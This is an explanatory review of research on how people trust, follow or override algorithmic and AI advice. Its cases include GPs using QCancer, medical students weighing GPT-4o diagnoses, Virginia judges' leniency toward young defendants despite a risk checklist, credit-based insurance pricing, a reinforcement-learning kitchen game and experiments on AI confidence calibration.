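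The form of the answer probably also matters. A GP can choose a number between 20% and 4%, but there is no midpoint between a psychologist's diagnosis of depression and a system's diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Psychologists also make diagnoses routinely, whereas GPs rarely state a cancer risk as a number. The GPs may therefore not have been very attached to their first estimates, which were higher than QCancer's in 70% of their answers.

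### When lower trust is the right response

Yang (2026), in *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment*, studied disagreement in four experiments with 859 physical education teachers, coaches and senior students. Participants judged a situation, such as a pupil's risk of injury, and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. Yang had invented the recommendation so that it either agreed with the participant's judgement or differed from it, usually by about two points on the response scale.

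In the first experiment, average trust was 5.42 after consistent advice and 4.31 after conflicting advice. The average weight on advice fell from 0.62 to 0.48. Participants could still have changed their judgements more after conflicting advice, because the weight measures the change as a share of the gap between judgement and advice. A weight of 0.48 on a two-point gap is a change of almost one point, while a weight of 0.62 on a half-point gap is a change of about 0.3. The consistent advice must have differed slightly from participants' judgements, since the weight is undefined when there is no gap.

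Disagreement also made participants less sure that they could reach a good decision with the system's help. In the third experiment, this effect was weaker among people who had scored higher on a test of psychological resilience at least two days earlier.

Yang warns against treating the loss of trust as a fault. None of the situations had an established right answer, so a participant who trusted the system less may have been stubborn or may have correctly judged the recommendation doubtful. Similarly, someone who feels less confident about deciding after a disagreement may have recognised that the case is hard.

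People are usually right to lose some trust in a system when it disagrees with them, as a made-up example shows. A coach answers yes-or-no questions about injuries correctly 70% of the time, the system is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so when they agree, the system is right in 56 of 62 cases, or 90%. Only the system is right in 24% of cases and only the coach in 14%, so when they disagree, the system is right in 24 of 38 cases, or 63%.

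The coach should trust a recommendation less after a disagreement, but should still follow it. A better coach, who is right 85% of the time, should not follow it, because the system would be right in only 41% of their disagreements. Nobody can tell from a drop in trust whether either coach has reacted well without knowing how accurate the coach and the system are.

There are other reasons for some caution about Yang's results. The surviving records don't show how Yang assigned participants to groups, which rule generated the recommendations, or whether some people took part in more than one experiment. Yang also did not preregister the analyses.

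### Medical students who predicted how much they would learn

Judging whether someone has overreacted to a disagreement is easier if we know their beliefs before and after the advice and how accurate the advice usually is. Khanna, Wang and colleagues collected these data from 257 medical students in China for *AI Transparency Paradox*. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses for each one. The student then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and could divide the points again. The model was right in about 73% of cases. Students earned more money, and larger donations for patients, for putting more probability on the correct diagnosis.

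Before each recommendation, students also predicted how concentrated their beliefs would be afterwards. The researchers measured concentration by squaring the five probabilities and adding them up, which gives 0.2 for an even spread and 1 for certainty. A student who puts 60% on one diagnosis and 10% on each of the others starts at 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. If this student expects to reach 0.88, the expected gain is

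(0.88 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.80

or 80% of the way to certainty. The actual averages were between 0.75 and 0.82, so students expected the advice to settle most of their doubts. They might have expected it either to confirm their diagnosis or to replace it, and the measure does not distinguish the two. Students who expected to learn more also tended to follow the advice more closely (a correlation of 0.68).

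Half the students saw only the recommendation, and half also saw written reasons that referred to the patient's symptoms. The average probability on the correct diagnosis was:

| Student's first diagnosis | AI's advice | Before | After, without reasons | After, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
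| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The second and third rows contain only disagreements, and the students moved a long way in both. Khanna and colleagues compare such moves with Bayes' rule. If a student gives a diagnosis the probability *p* and an AI that is right 73% of the time recommends it, the new probability should be

0.73*p* / (0.73*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.27/4)

The 0.27 is the AI's error rate, which the formula divides equally among the other four diagnoses. For the second row, *p* is 0.084 and the result is 50%. If students' beliefs varied around 8.4%, the average result would be below 50%. The students went to 74.6% even without reasons, so they gave the contradicting advice more weight than they would under the formula, whereas confirmation bias predicts that they would give it less.

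As the third row shows, students who had been right on their own gave the correct diagnosis a probability of only 35.7% after seeing wrong advice without reasons.

The students could still tell good advice from bad to some extent. Without reasons, correct advice that contradicted them moved them 66 points towards the right diagnosis, and wrong advice moved them 44 points away from it. With reasons, the shifts were 80 and 59 points. The reasons increased both shifts by about 14 points and left the difference between them almost unchanged.

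The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the working paper's main table and abstract disagree. In the table, reasons raised the probability participants gave the correct diagnosis by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong, but the abstract gives 4.3 and 4.6. The participants were students, who may defer to an AI more than experienced doctors would.

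### Whether explanations would have provoked more resistance

The GPs may have accepted QCancer's numbers partly because they had nothing specific to object to. A GP who sees "4 in 100" cannot tell whether the calculator gave too little weight to the patient's bleeding. Allocators at Tapestry could see how the formula worked but not how the model did, and they overruled the formula more often. The Portuguese job counsellors made worse decisions about graduates when the explanation listed their degree.

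But bare output conflicts had larger effects on other people. In Yang's fourth experiment, some participants saw only a recommendation and others also saw a reason for it. Their average trust was:

| | Consistent advice | Conflicting advice |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 5.26 | 4.45 |
| Reason given | 5.24 | 5.06 |

Disagreement reduced trust by 0.81 points when the algorithm's estimate came without an explanation and by 0.18 points when it came with one. The medical students also followed contradicting advice more when they saw an explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice about cars, people followed an AI more often when they saw how it had reached its advice, but they became no better at recognising its mistakes. Explanations made no difference to the Dutch police officers' trust. None of these four studies found that explanations made people resist the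 advice more.

However, an explanation that cites a patient's symptoms to support a diagnosis is unlikely to contradict what a medical student believes about those symptoms. An explanation with a feature conflict, such as one that links rectal bleeding with a lower risk of cancer, might provoke resistance that a number alone does not, but these experiments were not designed to test that.

The GPs also had other reasons to accept the advice. They had volunteered for a study about algorithms, and their average attitude towards cancer risk calculators was mildly positive, at 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 9. This might explain why telling half of them how QCancer worked and how accurate it was made no clear difference to their estimates. But the GPs had to commit to an estimate first, which probably made them follow the algorithm less. Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making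 in face matching*, found that people relied less on an AI's advice, whether right or wrong, when it was delayed and shown only selectively.

The GPs may not behave in their own practices as they did in the experiment. Of the 47 who knew they had a risk calculator at work, 19 never used it.

A direct test would be fairly easy because QCancer's code is public. Researchers could ask GPs how much they think each symptom raises the risk, then show all of them QCancer's estimate and show half of them how much each symptom contributed to it. If feature conflicts cause resistance, the GPs who see the contributions should move their estimates toward QCancer's less than the other GPs do for patients whose symptoms they and QCancer weigh very differently. For the remaining patients, both groups should move their estimates by about the same amount.

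## Judges who treated youth as a reason for leniency

Like GPs deciding on a referral, judges who sentence young people have to weigh more than the predicted risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies a risk score in the US state of Virginia that counts youth heavily against a defendant, although judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency.

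### Thirteen points for being under 30

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The state's sentencing commission designed a checklist to select them, tried it in six court districts and introduced it statewide in July 2002.

The commission developed the checklist from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders. It predicts whether an offender will be convicted of a new felony (a serious crime) within three years of returning to the community. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for features such as the type of offence, criminal record, sex, employment, marital status and age. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison add only nine. Defendants get a score only if their offence was a drug crime,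 theft or fraud, they have no violent convictions, and the state's ordinary sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison.

If the score is below a cutoff, the officer ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The alternative is *diversion*, which usually means probation or a short jail term instead of prison. The judge can ignore the recommendation. The worksheets behind the cover sheet list the points, so a judge can look up how much a defendant's age added to the score. The sheets do not give the probability of reoffending for a given score.

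Stevenson and Doleac use "judges" as shorthand, but most cases end in guilty pleas. Prosecutors see the score during negotiations and shape many of the sentences.

### How far judges followed the score

Judges diverted 44% of the defendants whose box was ticked and 16% of the other defendants with a score. They would have diverted some of the first group without the box, so Stevenson and Doleac measured its effect by comparing defendants just above the cutoff with those just below it. These two groups should be alike in almost everything except the box. Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

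The effect was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. They cite a survey of Virginia judges in which 38% said they relied primarily on their own experience. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". That judge seems to doubt predictions in general, which is different from objecting to the use of age.

Judges may also follow a score for reasons other than its accuracy. Virginia has a separate checklist for sex offences, which can only recommend longer sentences. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected lenient judges from public anger, an explanation that several judges also suggested.

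### Shorter sentences at the same score

Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the guidelines. This was true whether or not the box was ticked.

One possible reason is that judges recognised young people whose risk the checklist had overestimated. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in the *Online Appendix* to the published study, tested this by training a second model, a random forest, on more features. They then compared defendants who had the same judge, the same recommended sentence and the same risk according to both models. The sentences still differed:

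| Defendant | Sentence compared with similar defendants |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

The figure for young defendants was also 23% before the researchers took the second model into account, so there is no sign, at least from the recorded features, that judges had spotted the safer ones. The records omit some of what a judge sees in court, such as remorse or a supportive family.

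Leniency toward younger defendants with the same score does not quite prove that judges treat youth as mitigating. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old both score 30, but 13 of the younger defendant's points are for age and none of the older defendant's are. The older defendant must have 13 more points for other things, such as a longer criminal record, so a judge who ignores age will be more lenient to the 20-year-old. Comparing defendants with the same recommended sentence, which reflects the offence and the record, removes part of this difference but perhaps not all of it.

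Either way, judges greatly weakened the effect of the checklist on young people. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences in the two years before and after its introduction, and subtracted the change among defendants who were not eligible for a score. They also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. The changes for defendants under 23, relative to older ones, were:

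| | What happened | If judges had always followed the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | roughly +50% |

The simulated figure depends on the sentences the researchers assume, but it stayed between 8 and 16 points in four alternative versions in the appendix.

### Prison, reoffending and race

The checklist did not reduce imprisonment among nonviolent offenders overall. Judges sent fewer low-scoring defendants to jail or prison, but they seem to have taken the lack of a tick as a reason to treat other defendants more harshly. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

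Reoffending did not fall in Virginia, although locking up riskier people instead of safer ones should reduce crime. An earlier simulation of pretrial detention by Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested a reduction of up to 24%. For Virginia, the estimate in the appendix is a rise of 0.8 points in new felony convictions within three years, with a standard error of 0.5, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

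Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of this disappointing result to judges' leniency toward young defendants, because judges were declining to use youth, one of the best predictors of reoffending, as a reason for harsher sentences. They found no evidence that prison was causing more crime. Defendants just above the cutoff, who got harsher sentences, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years.

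The checklist was also a weak predictor. Its AUC was 0.579, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the random forest's was only 0.591. Even if judges had treated all ages alike, changing sentences by 7% and 10% based on such a weak score would probably not have reduced crime much.

Race was not on the checklist, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence to get a low-risk score. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in the racial gap in sentencing, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the box, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants, partly because these judges more often made exceptions for white defendants with high scores. The discretion that let judges be lenient with young defendants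 also let them treat defendants unequally by race, so an override does not necessarily rest on a principle.

The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration but longer sentences for young people. The finding on incarceration is less certain than the one on young people's sentences. In the four alternative simulations, the effect on incarceration ranges from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 5.

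### Why a better model would not settle it

Slobogin and Stevenson (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, point out that youth can count both for and against a defendant at sentencing. Young people are more likely to reoffend, which is a reason to lock them up. But they are also more impulsive and more easily led by their peers, so many people consider them less to blame and therefore see a reason for a shorter sentence. A judge can consistently believe that a young defendant is both more likely to reoffend and less to blame.

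A judge who does so has no feature conflict with the checklist, because both link youth with higher risk. The judge objects to the *use* of the feature. To see the difference, imagine a judge who jails a defendant if

risk of reoffending (in %) + 2 × blame (from 0 to 10) > 31

A 20-year-old with a 20% risk of reoffending and a blame rating of 5 gets a score of 30 and goes free, while a 40-year-old with a 14% risk and a blame rating of 9 gets a score of 32 and goes to jail. The judge knows that the younger defendant is more likely to reoffend.

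A model can supply only the first number, the risk estimate. If a more accurate model estimated the younger defendant's risk at 23%, the total would be 33 and the judge would change this decision. But the judge would have no reason to change the blame rating or the weight of 2, and would still treat the next 20-year-old more leniently than an equally risky 40-year-old.

Better models are also unlikely to solve the problem by dropping age. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) summarises Slobogin and Stevenson's analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that many American courts use. On average, 18-year-old defendants have violence scores twice as high as those of 40-year-olds. Seven other tools give youth at least as much weight as criminal history.

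Explaining the score would not resolve the disagreement either, but it could help judges act on their view. Slobogin and Stevenson estimate that about 60% of the COMPAS violence score is attributable to age, and argue that courts should be told this. Judges who see only "high risk" may assume that the defendant has a bad record. If they learn that most of the score comes from the defendant being 19, they can allow for that, and will probably override the score more often.

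Some reasons for leniency depend on factual beliefs that evidence could show to be wrong. A judge may believe that prison does particular harm to impressionable people and makes them more likely to reoffend. This is a belief about the effect of prison rather than about how age predicts crime. Stevenson and Doleac looked for such an effect among defendants under 23 and did not find one, but their sample was too small to rule it out.

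Some of the young people these judges spare will commit crimes that prison would have prevented. The opposite policy also does harm. *Young and Dangerous*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects that risk tools lead to longer sentences for young offenders than for older ones for the same conduct. Stevenson and Doleac note that if preventing crime were the only aim, prisons should be full of young people. Researchers can use data on reoffending to measure how large each harm is, but the data can't settle which one a court should accept.

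### How an observer could misread the overrides

Judges could override the algorithm in favour of young defendants for different reasons. One might think that age does not predict reoffending, another that it does but young people deserve mercy, and a third that prison would make a young defendant worse. A researcher who inferred the judges' beliefs from their overrides, as Wan and colleagues did with job counsellors, might miss these differences and conclude that the judges wrongly believe youth is a sign of low risk. Crime statistics by age might persuade the first judge, but the second already accepts them, and the third would need a study of what prison does to young people.

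Leniency toward young defendants also affects estimates of how much an algorithm could improve decisions. A simulation that assumes judges care only about risk counts every release of a high-risk 19-year-old as a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason. They expect the same problem in bail decisions because judges are reluctant to jail teenagers there too, even though preventing misconduct is supposed to be the only ground for detention.

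The view that judges knowingly showed leniency to young defendants is also an inference, since nobody asked the Virginia judges to predict who would reoffend. The long legal tradition of leniency towards the young makes it more plausible than a widespread false belief about age and crime. Researchers could test it directly by asking judges for a prediction and a sentence separately, as GPs in the cancer experiments gave both a risk estimate and a referral rating. If judges rated young defendants as high-risk and still diverted them, the reason could not be a false belief that young people are low-risk.

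### Newer evidence from courts and a parole experiment

Virginia's modest results seem typical. *Man and Machine Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Decision Making* (2026), a review of research from several fields, concludes that the effect of such tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions is "modest or nonexistent". According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges have another reason to be wary, because relying on a score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can damage their legitimacy.

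*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide more fairly when they see how biased a model is. The researchers asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from real COMPAS records. They had altered the profiles so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history and reoffending. Participants saw profiles alone, with a recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias, in varying order. Half the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers generated the charts from random numbers.

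Accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates shrank:

| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected from luck alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

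Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. The last row, which is not from their paper, gives a reason to doubt this. It shows the average gap for participants who are right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's race. With only four Black and four white candidates, such a participant will often be right about three of one group and two of the other, which counts as a gap of 25 points. The gap shrinks as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody becomes fairer. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no problem with the unequal numbers, but in all three conditions the observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce.

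Participants in the experiment also didn't face the judges' dilemma. Race predicted nothing in the altered profiles, so participants could ignore it without making worse predictions, whereas a judge who disregards youth loses information about risk.

### Credit scores and car insurance

American lawmakers had a related dispute with car insurers, who in the early 1990s began charging more to people with low credit scores. A credit score summarises how someone has borrowed and repaid money. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat analysed more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from the debate in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019).

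The scores do predict insurance costs. A federal study reported in Insurance Journal (2007) found that drivers in the lowest tenth of scores were 1.7 to more than 2 times as risky as those in the highest tenth. Most regulators came to accept the correlation but still wanted to know why it existed.

Insurers replied that this was irrelevant. The industry usually considers a price fair if it matches the costs a company expects from a customer. A lawyer for Allstate told Congress in 2003 that the company relied on "the fact of its predictive power, not on the explanation". The actuary Michael Miller argued in 2009 that no rating factor could pass a causal test: "Past accidents do not cause future accidents."

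But the lawmakers wanted a plausible story about whether people with low scores *deserved* to pay more, not statistical proof of a cause. The insurers' story was that careless people both miss payments and drive badly, and most lawmakers were willing to charge people for carelessness.

Arkansas's insurance commissioner, Jay Bradford, gave a different explanation. Someone with a good income can pay to fix a dented door without telling the insurer, while someone on the minimum wage has to file a claim. Suppose 10 in 100 drivers in each group have an accident, but 5 of the richer drivers and 9 of the poorer ones file a claim. Low credit scores would then predict claims even though both groups drive equally well. The poorer group would still cost the insurer more, but many lawmakers thought it wrong to charge people more for being poor.

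This dispute differs from the one over young offenders because the lawmakers' moral judgement depended partly on which explanation was true, so evidence could change their minds. United Policyholders' *Insurers Say Data Shows Low Credit Scores Predict Risky Driver Behaviors* (2024) describes evidence that an insurers' association later offered. Devices in cars had recorded people with low scores braking and accelerating hard more often. This supports the explanation that they are careless, although people may also brake hard because they have to drive in heavy traffic.

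Lawmakers also asked why people had low credit scores, which better data on driving would not explain. Some people had lost a job or fallen ill. A Michigan legislator described grandparents who had paid cash for everything and so had almost no credit history. A lawmaker who admires people for avoiding debt would not accept any correlation with claims as a reason to charge them more. Kiviat's national survey in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* found that ordinary Americans also judged some kinds of data much less fair to use than others, even when told that all of them predicted claims.

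Lawmakers mostly responded by making exceptions. A model law that 29 states adopted in whole or in part requires insurers to make allowances for people whose credit was damaged by events such as serious illness, divorce, the death of a close relative or involuntary job loss. Only four states banned the scores outright. A ban takes away discounts from people with high scores. When Oregon voters seemed likely to approve one in 2006, the industry spent $5 million campaigning against it.

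## Game players who learned when to follow counterintuitive machine advice

Unlike the Portuguese job counsellors, who never heard whether their ratings had been right, players of a computer game can find out within minutes whether their decisions were good. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) used such a game to test advice that many players thought was wrong. Compliance with the advice more than doubled over four rounds.

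### A kitchen without its chef

Players manage a virtual kitchen and try to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. A worker has to chop the meat for each burger, then cook it, then plate it. The three workers need different numbers of steps for each task:

| | Chop | Cook | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players see how long a task takes only after they assign it. In the harder version of the game, they play two rounds with all three workers. Then the chef leaves, and they play four more rounds with only the sous-chef and the server.

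When the kitchen is fully staffed, the server should never cook, and most players work this out. After the chef leaves, the best possible result is 34 steps, which, according to Bastani and colleagues, requires the server to cook two of the four burgers. If the sous-chef cooked all four, the cooking alone would take 32 steps, and chopping before it and plating after it would bring the round to at least 35.

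This is close to a feature conflict in which the feature is the number of burgers the server cooks and the label is the total time. Players correctly believed that the server cooks slowly, but wrongly concluded that the server should cook once or not at all.

### How the algorithm chose its tip

The researchers first recorded the moves of 172 people who played this version without tips. They then trained a neural network to play well by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves through trial and error. They used the network to estimate a value *Q* for each possible move in each situation. Because every step takes one point off the score, *Q* is minus the number of steps still needed if the player makes that move and plays perfectly afterwards.

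The algorithm then went through a list of simple tips. For each one, it took the recorded games, replaced the player's move wherever the tip applied, and calculated

score of the tip = average over games of the sum of *Q*(situation, move after applying the tip)

Suppose a player gives a burger to the sous-chef, which leaves 22 more steps, when giving it to the server would have left only 20. A tip that corrects this move gains two points. A tip scores well if it corrects mistakes that are common and waste many steps.

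The winning tip was "server should cook twice". The researchers compared it with two others. A simpler algorithm, which looked for moves the network made often, whether or not they mattered much, chose "sous-chef should plate twice". The other tip came from 172 earlier players, who had picked the most useful tip from a list. Their favourite was "server should cook once" (28% of votes), followed by "server should never cook" (24%). The best players among them had the same favourite.

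### Compliance and results over four rounds

In the main experiment, 1,011 new players saw one of the three tips or none, without being told where the tip came from. Players who got no tip mostly let the server cook once, so the algorithm's tip contradicted what players usually did without help. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 33% of players commented negatively on the algorithm's tip, compared with 17% for the tip other players had chosen. One player who came to accept the algorithm's tip wrote, "At first I didn't follow it because it seemed counter intuitive".

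Compliance with the algorithm's tip stayed below compliance with the players' tip, even after it had more than doubled. The average numbers of steps, from Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri's *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, were:

| Round without the chef | No tip | Server cooks twice | Server cooks once | Sous-chef plates twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
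| First | 38.73 | 38.19 | 38.26 | 38.74 |
| Second | 38.21 | 37.77 | 37.85 | 38.38 |
| Third | 38.17 | 37.25 | 37.62 | 38.42 |
| Fourth | 37.82 | 37.14 | 37.62 | 38.37 |

Players without a tip needed three rounds to perform as well as players with the algorithm's tip did in their first. But the final advantage was 0.7 steps, less than half of the 1.8 steps the algorithm had predicted for the average player. Its prediction assumed everyone would follow the tip and then play well.

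Most of the gain went to players who worked out the whole strategy. In the last round, 19% of players who got the algorithm's tip achieved the perfect score of 34, compared with fewer than 1% in every other group. The other 81% must have averaged about 37.9 steps, roughly the same as players who got no tip. The tip may still have helped them, because the 81% exclude their group's best players, while the average for the group without a tip includes its best players.

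Players who saw the tip "server should cook twice" also tended to discover that the sous-chef should plate twice and the server should chop once. Players who saw "sous-chef should plate twice" did not discover the other parts of the strategy, and ended up slower than those who got no tip. Their tip was correct, but it concerned the end of the round, when it was too late to fix the cooking.

In a follow-up with 1,496 players, Bastani and colleagues tested whether pushing people to comply would help. They paid some players to follow the algorithm's tip in the first two rounds without the chef. In the last round, after the payments had stopped, these players' compliance was still 18% higher than that of unpaid players, but they were only 0.4 steps faster. Combining payment with a message that successful players had followed the tip raised compliance by 13% but barely changed speed.

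The analysis excludes nearly half of the 1,965 people who started the harder version of the main experiment, for reasons including dropping out, taking more than 45 steps in a round and failing a check. If the strange tip led more weak players to quit than the other tips did, the comparison exaggerates its benefit.

### What repeated play supplies

The kitchen is the same in every round, and the same moves always give the same result. A player can have the server cook once in one round and twice in another, then compare two results obtained a few minutes apart. Zara's managers, by contrast, at first saw only their revenue, with nothing to compare it to. Experimenting in the game is also cheap, since a bad round costs a player less than a dollar in lost bonus.

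Even so, players' results did not always show whether the tip was good. One player tried it in the second round and did worse, then did badly again in the third and gave up on it. The tip works only when combined with the right chopping and plating, so a player can follow it and still do badly.

Rising compliance is weak evidence that players were learning from results, because it rose for all three tips, including the one that made people slower. Players may have become better at carrying out whichever tip they had read. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because every player saw the result of every round.

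### Outcome feedback compared with explanations

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, varied whether people saw the actual outcomes. In two experiments with 1,511 people in total, participants estimated how likely it was that couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date. They judged 12 couples, first unaided and then with predictions from a model that was about 79% accurate. The first two couples were for practice.

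Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a chart of which features mattered to the model overall, and some saw which features had mattered for that couple. After each final estimate, half of each group also learned what the couple had decided. The researchers measured trust by the weight participants gave the advice, and performance by the distance between the final estimate and the outcome (0 or 1).

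The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Each effect is the midpoint of its published confidence interval, and a negative effect on error is an improvement.

| | Weight on advice, experiment 1 | Weight on advice, experiment 2 | Error, experiment 1 | Error, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | +0.30 | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Overall explanation | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
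| Explanation of the case | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Feedback clearly increased the weight players gave to advice in both experiments, but it significantly reduced errors only in the first. Neither kind of explanation reliably affected trust or significantly affected errors, and adding explanations to feedback had no detectable extra benefit.

Feedback made people react more strongly in both directions. The share of answers that went past the model's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People who had followed the model and then seen it fail were more likely to contradict it on later couples. A model that is right 79% of the time is wrong on roughly two couples in ten, so a participant could easily give a single failure too much weight.

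Ahn and colleagues attribute the small gain in performance to these extreme reactions, but some exaggeration can lower the error they measure. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, someone who answers 70% has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while someone who answers 100% has an expected error of 0.30. In the experiments, errors kept falling as people went past the model's prediction, until they had moved about twice as far as needed to reach it. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from more extreme answers rather than better judgement.

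### When two confidence levels point the wrong way

Many models report a confidence level with each prediction, which should help people decide when to follow them. Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez argued in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that confidence levels can fail to help even if they are *calibrated*, meaning that events the model rates at 60% happen 60% of the time. The model's confidence also has to be aligned with the user's own.

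They call this *human-alignment*. It requires that if both the person and the AI are at least as confident of an outcome in one group of cases as in another, the outcome is at least as common in that group. In symbols, with *h* for the person's confidence before seeing the AI's, *a* for the AI's confidence and *Y* = 1 for the outcome:

if *h* ≤ *h′* and *a* ≤ *a′*, then P(*Y* = 1 | *h*, *a*) ≤ P(*Y* = 1 | *h′*, *a′*)

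An invented employment service shows what happens otherwise. A counsellor sees 400 people, 100 in each cell of this table, and has to say who will be unemployed for a year. The cells show how many actually are:

| | Counsellor has little worry | Counsellor is worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives 60% | 85 | 35 |
| AI gives 40% | 45 | 35 |

The AI is calibrated, since 120 of the 200 people it rates at 60% stay unemployed, as do 80 of the 200 it rates at 40%. The best rule predicts long unemployment only for people in the top left cell, and is right about 85 + 65 + 55 + 65 = 270 people. But a counsellor who follows this rule has to predict long unemployment for people who cause little worry, and not for people with the same AI rating who cause more worry.

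Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person would never do this, because greater confidence in an outcome should never make someone less willing to predict it. If so, the counsellor's best option is to follow the AI and ignore their own worry, which gives 240 correct answers. This limit applies to people who take both signals at face value. Someone who had seen the table could do better by learning to treat their own worry as a sign that the outcome is less likely.

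A false belief about a feature doesn't necessarily cause this problem. If the AI already uses the feature correctly and the counsellor has no other information, people with the same AI score have the same risk however worried the counsellor is about them, so the worry is useless but not misleading. Alignment fails when the AI's score misses something that affects risk and the counsellor's confidence changes in the wrong direction in response to it.

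### A card game with stacked samples

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea with a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's estimate of the probability of red and could change their guess before the game revealed the card.

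Three groups of about 100 people used the same AI, but the researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards each group saw. Misalignment, measured as the largest violation of the condition above, was 6 percentage points when the 21 cards were a fair sample, 10 when the sample exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's figure, and 20 when it hid that difference.

Players whose first guess was not the best for the pile switched to the best guess at least 15 points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned one. In a fourth group, the researchers corrected the AI's probabilities using data from earlier players. This cut the largest violation from 20 points to 12 but improved final guesses by only about 2 points.

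The theoretical limit on rational users cannot explain the 15-point difference, because the best results such users could have achieved were nearly the same across the groups. A simpler explanation is that players in the worst-aligned group often made the same mistake as the AI. For example, the AI might give 54% for red when most of the pile is black. The game showed this group extra red cards, so the player also guessed red and had no reason to switch after seeing the AI's figure. Human-alignment is therefore different from agreement, since the worst-aligned players often agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

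*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) raises the related concern that people's self-confidence may move towards the AI's confidence, which would make it harder for them to tell when to rely on their own judgement.

### Learning to read confidence backwards

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct misleading confidence. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common, with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours were in fact equally common, so people could succeed only by learning what the confidence meant. They got feedback after each of 50 trials. Their accuracy was:

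| The AI's confidence was | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned within minutes to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident. In the group where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people still had an accuracy of 60% or less in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

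Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula:

log-odds that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × log-odds of its stated confidence

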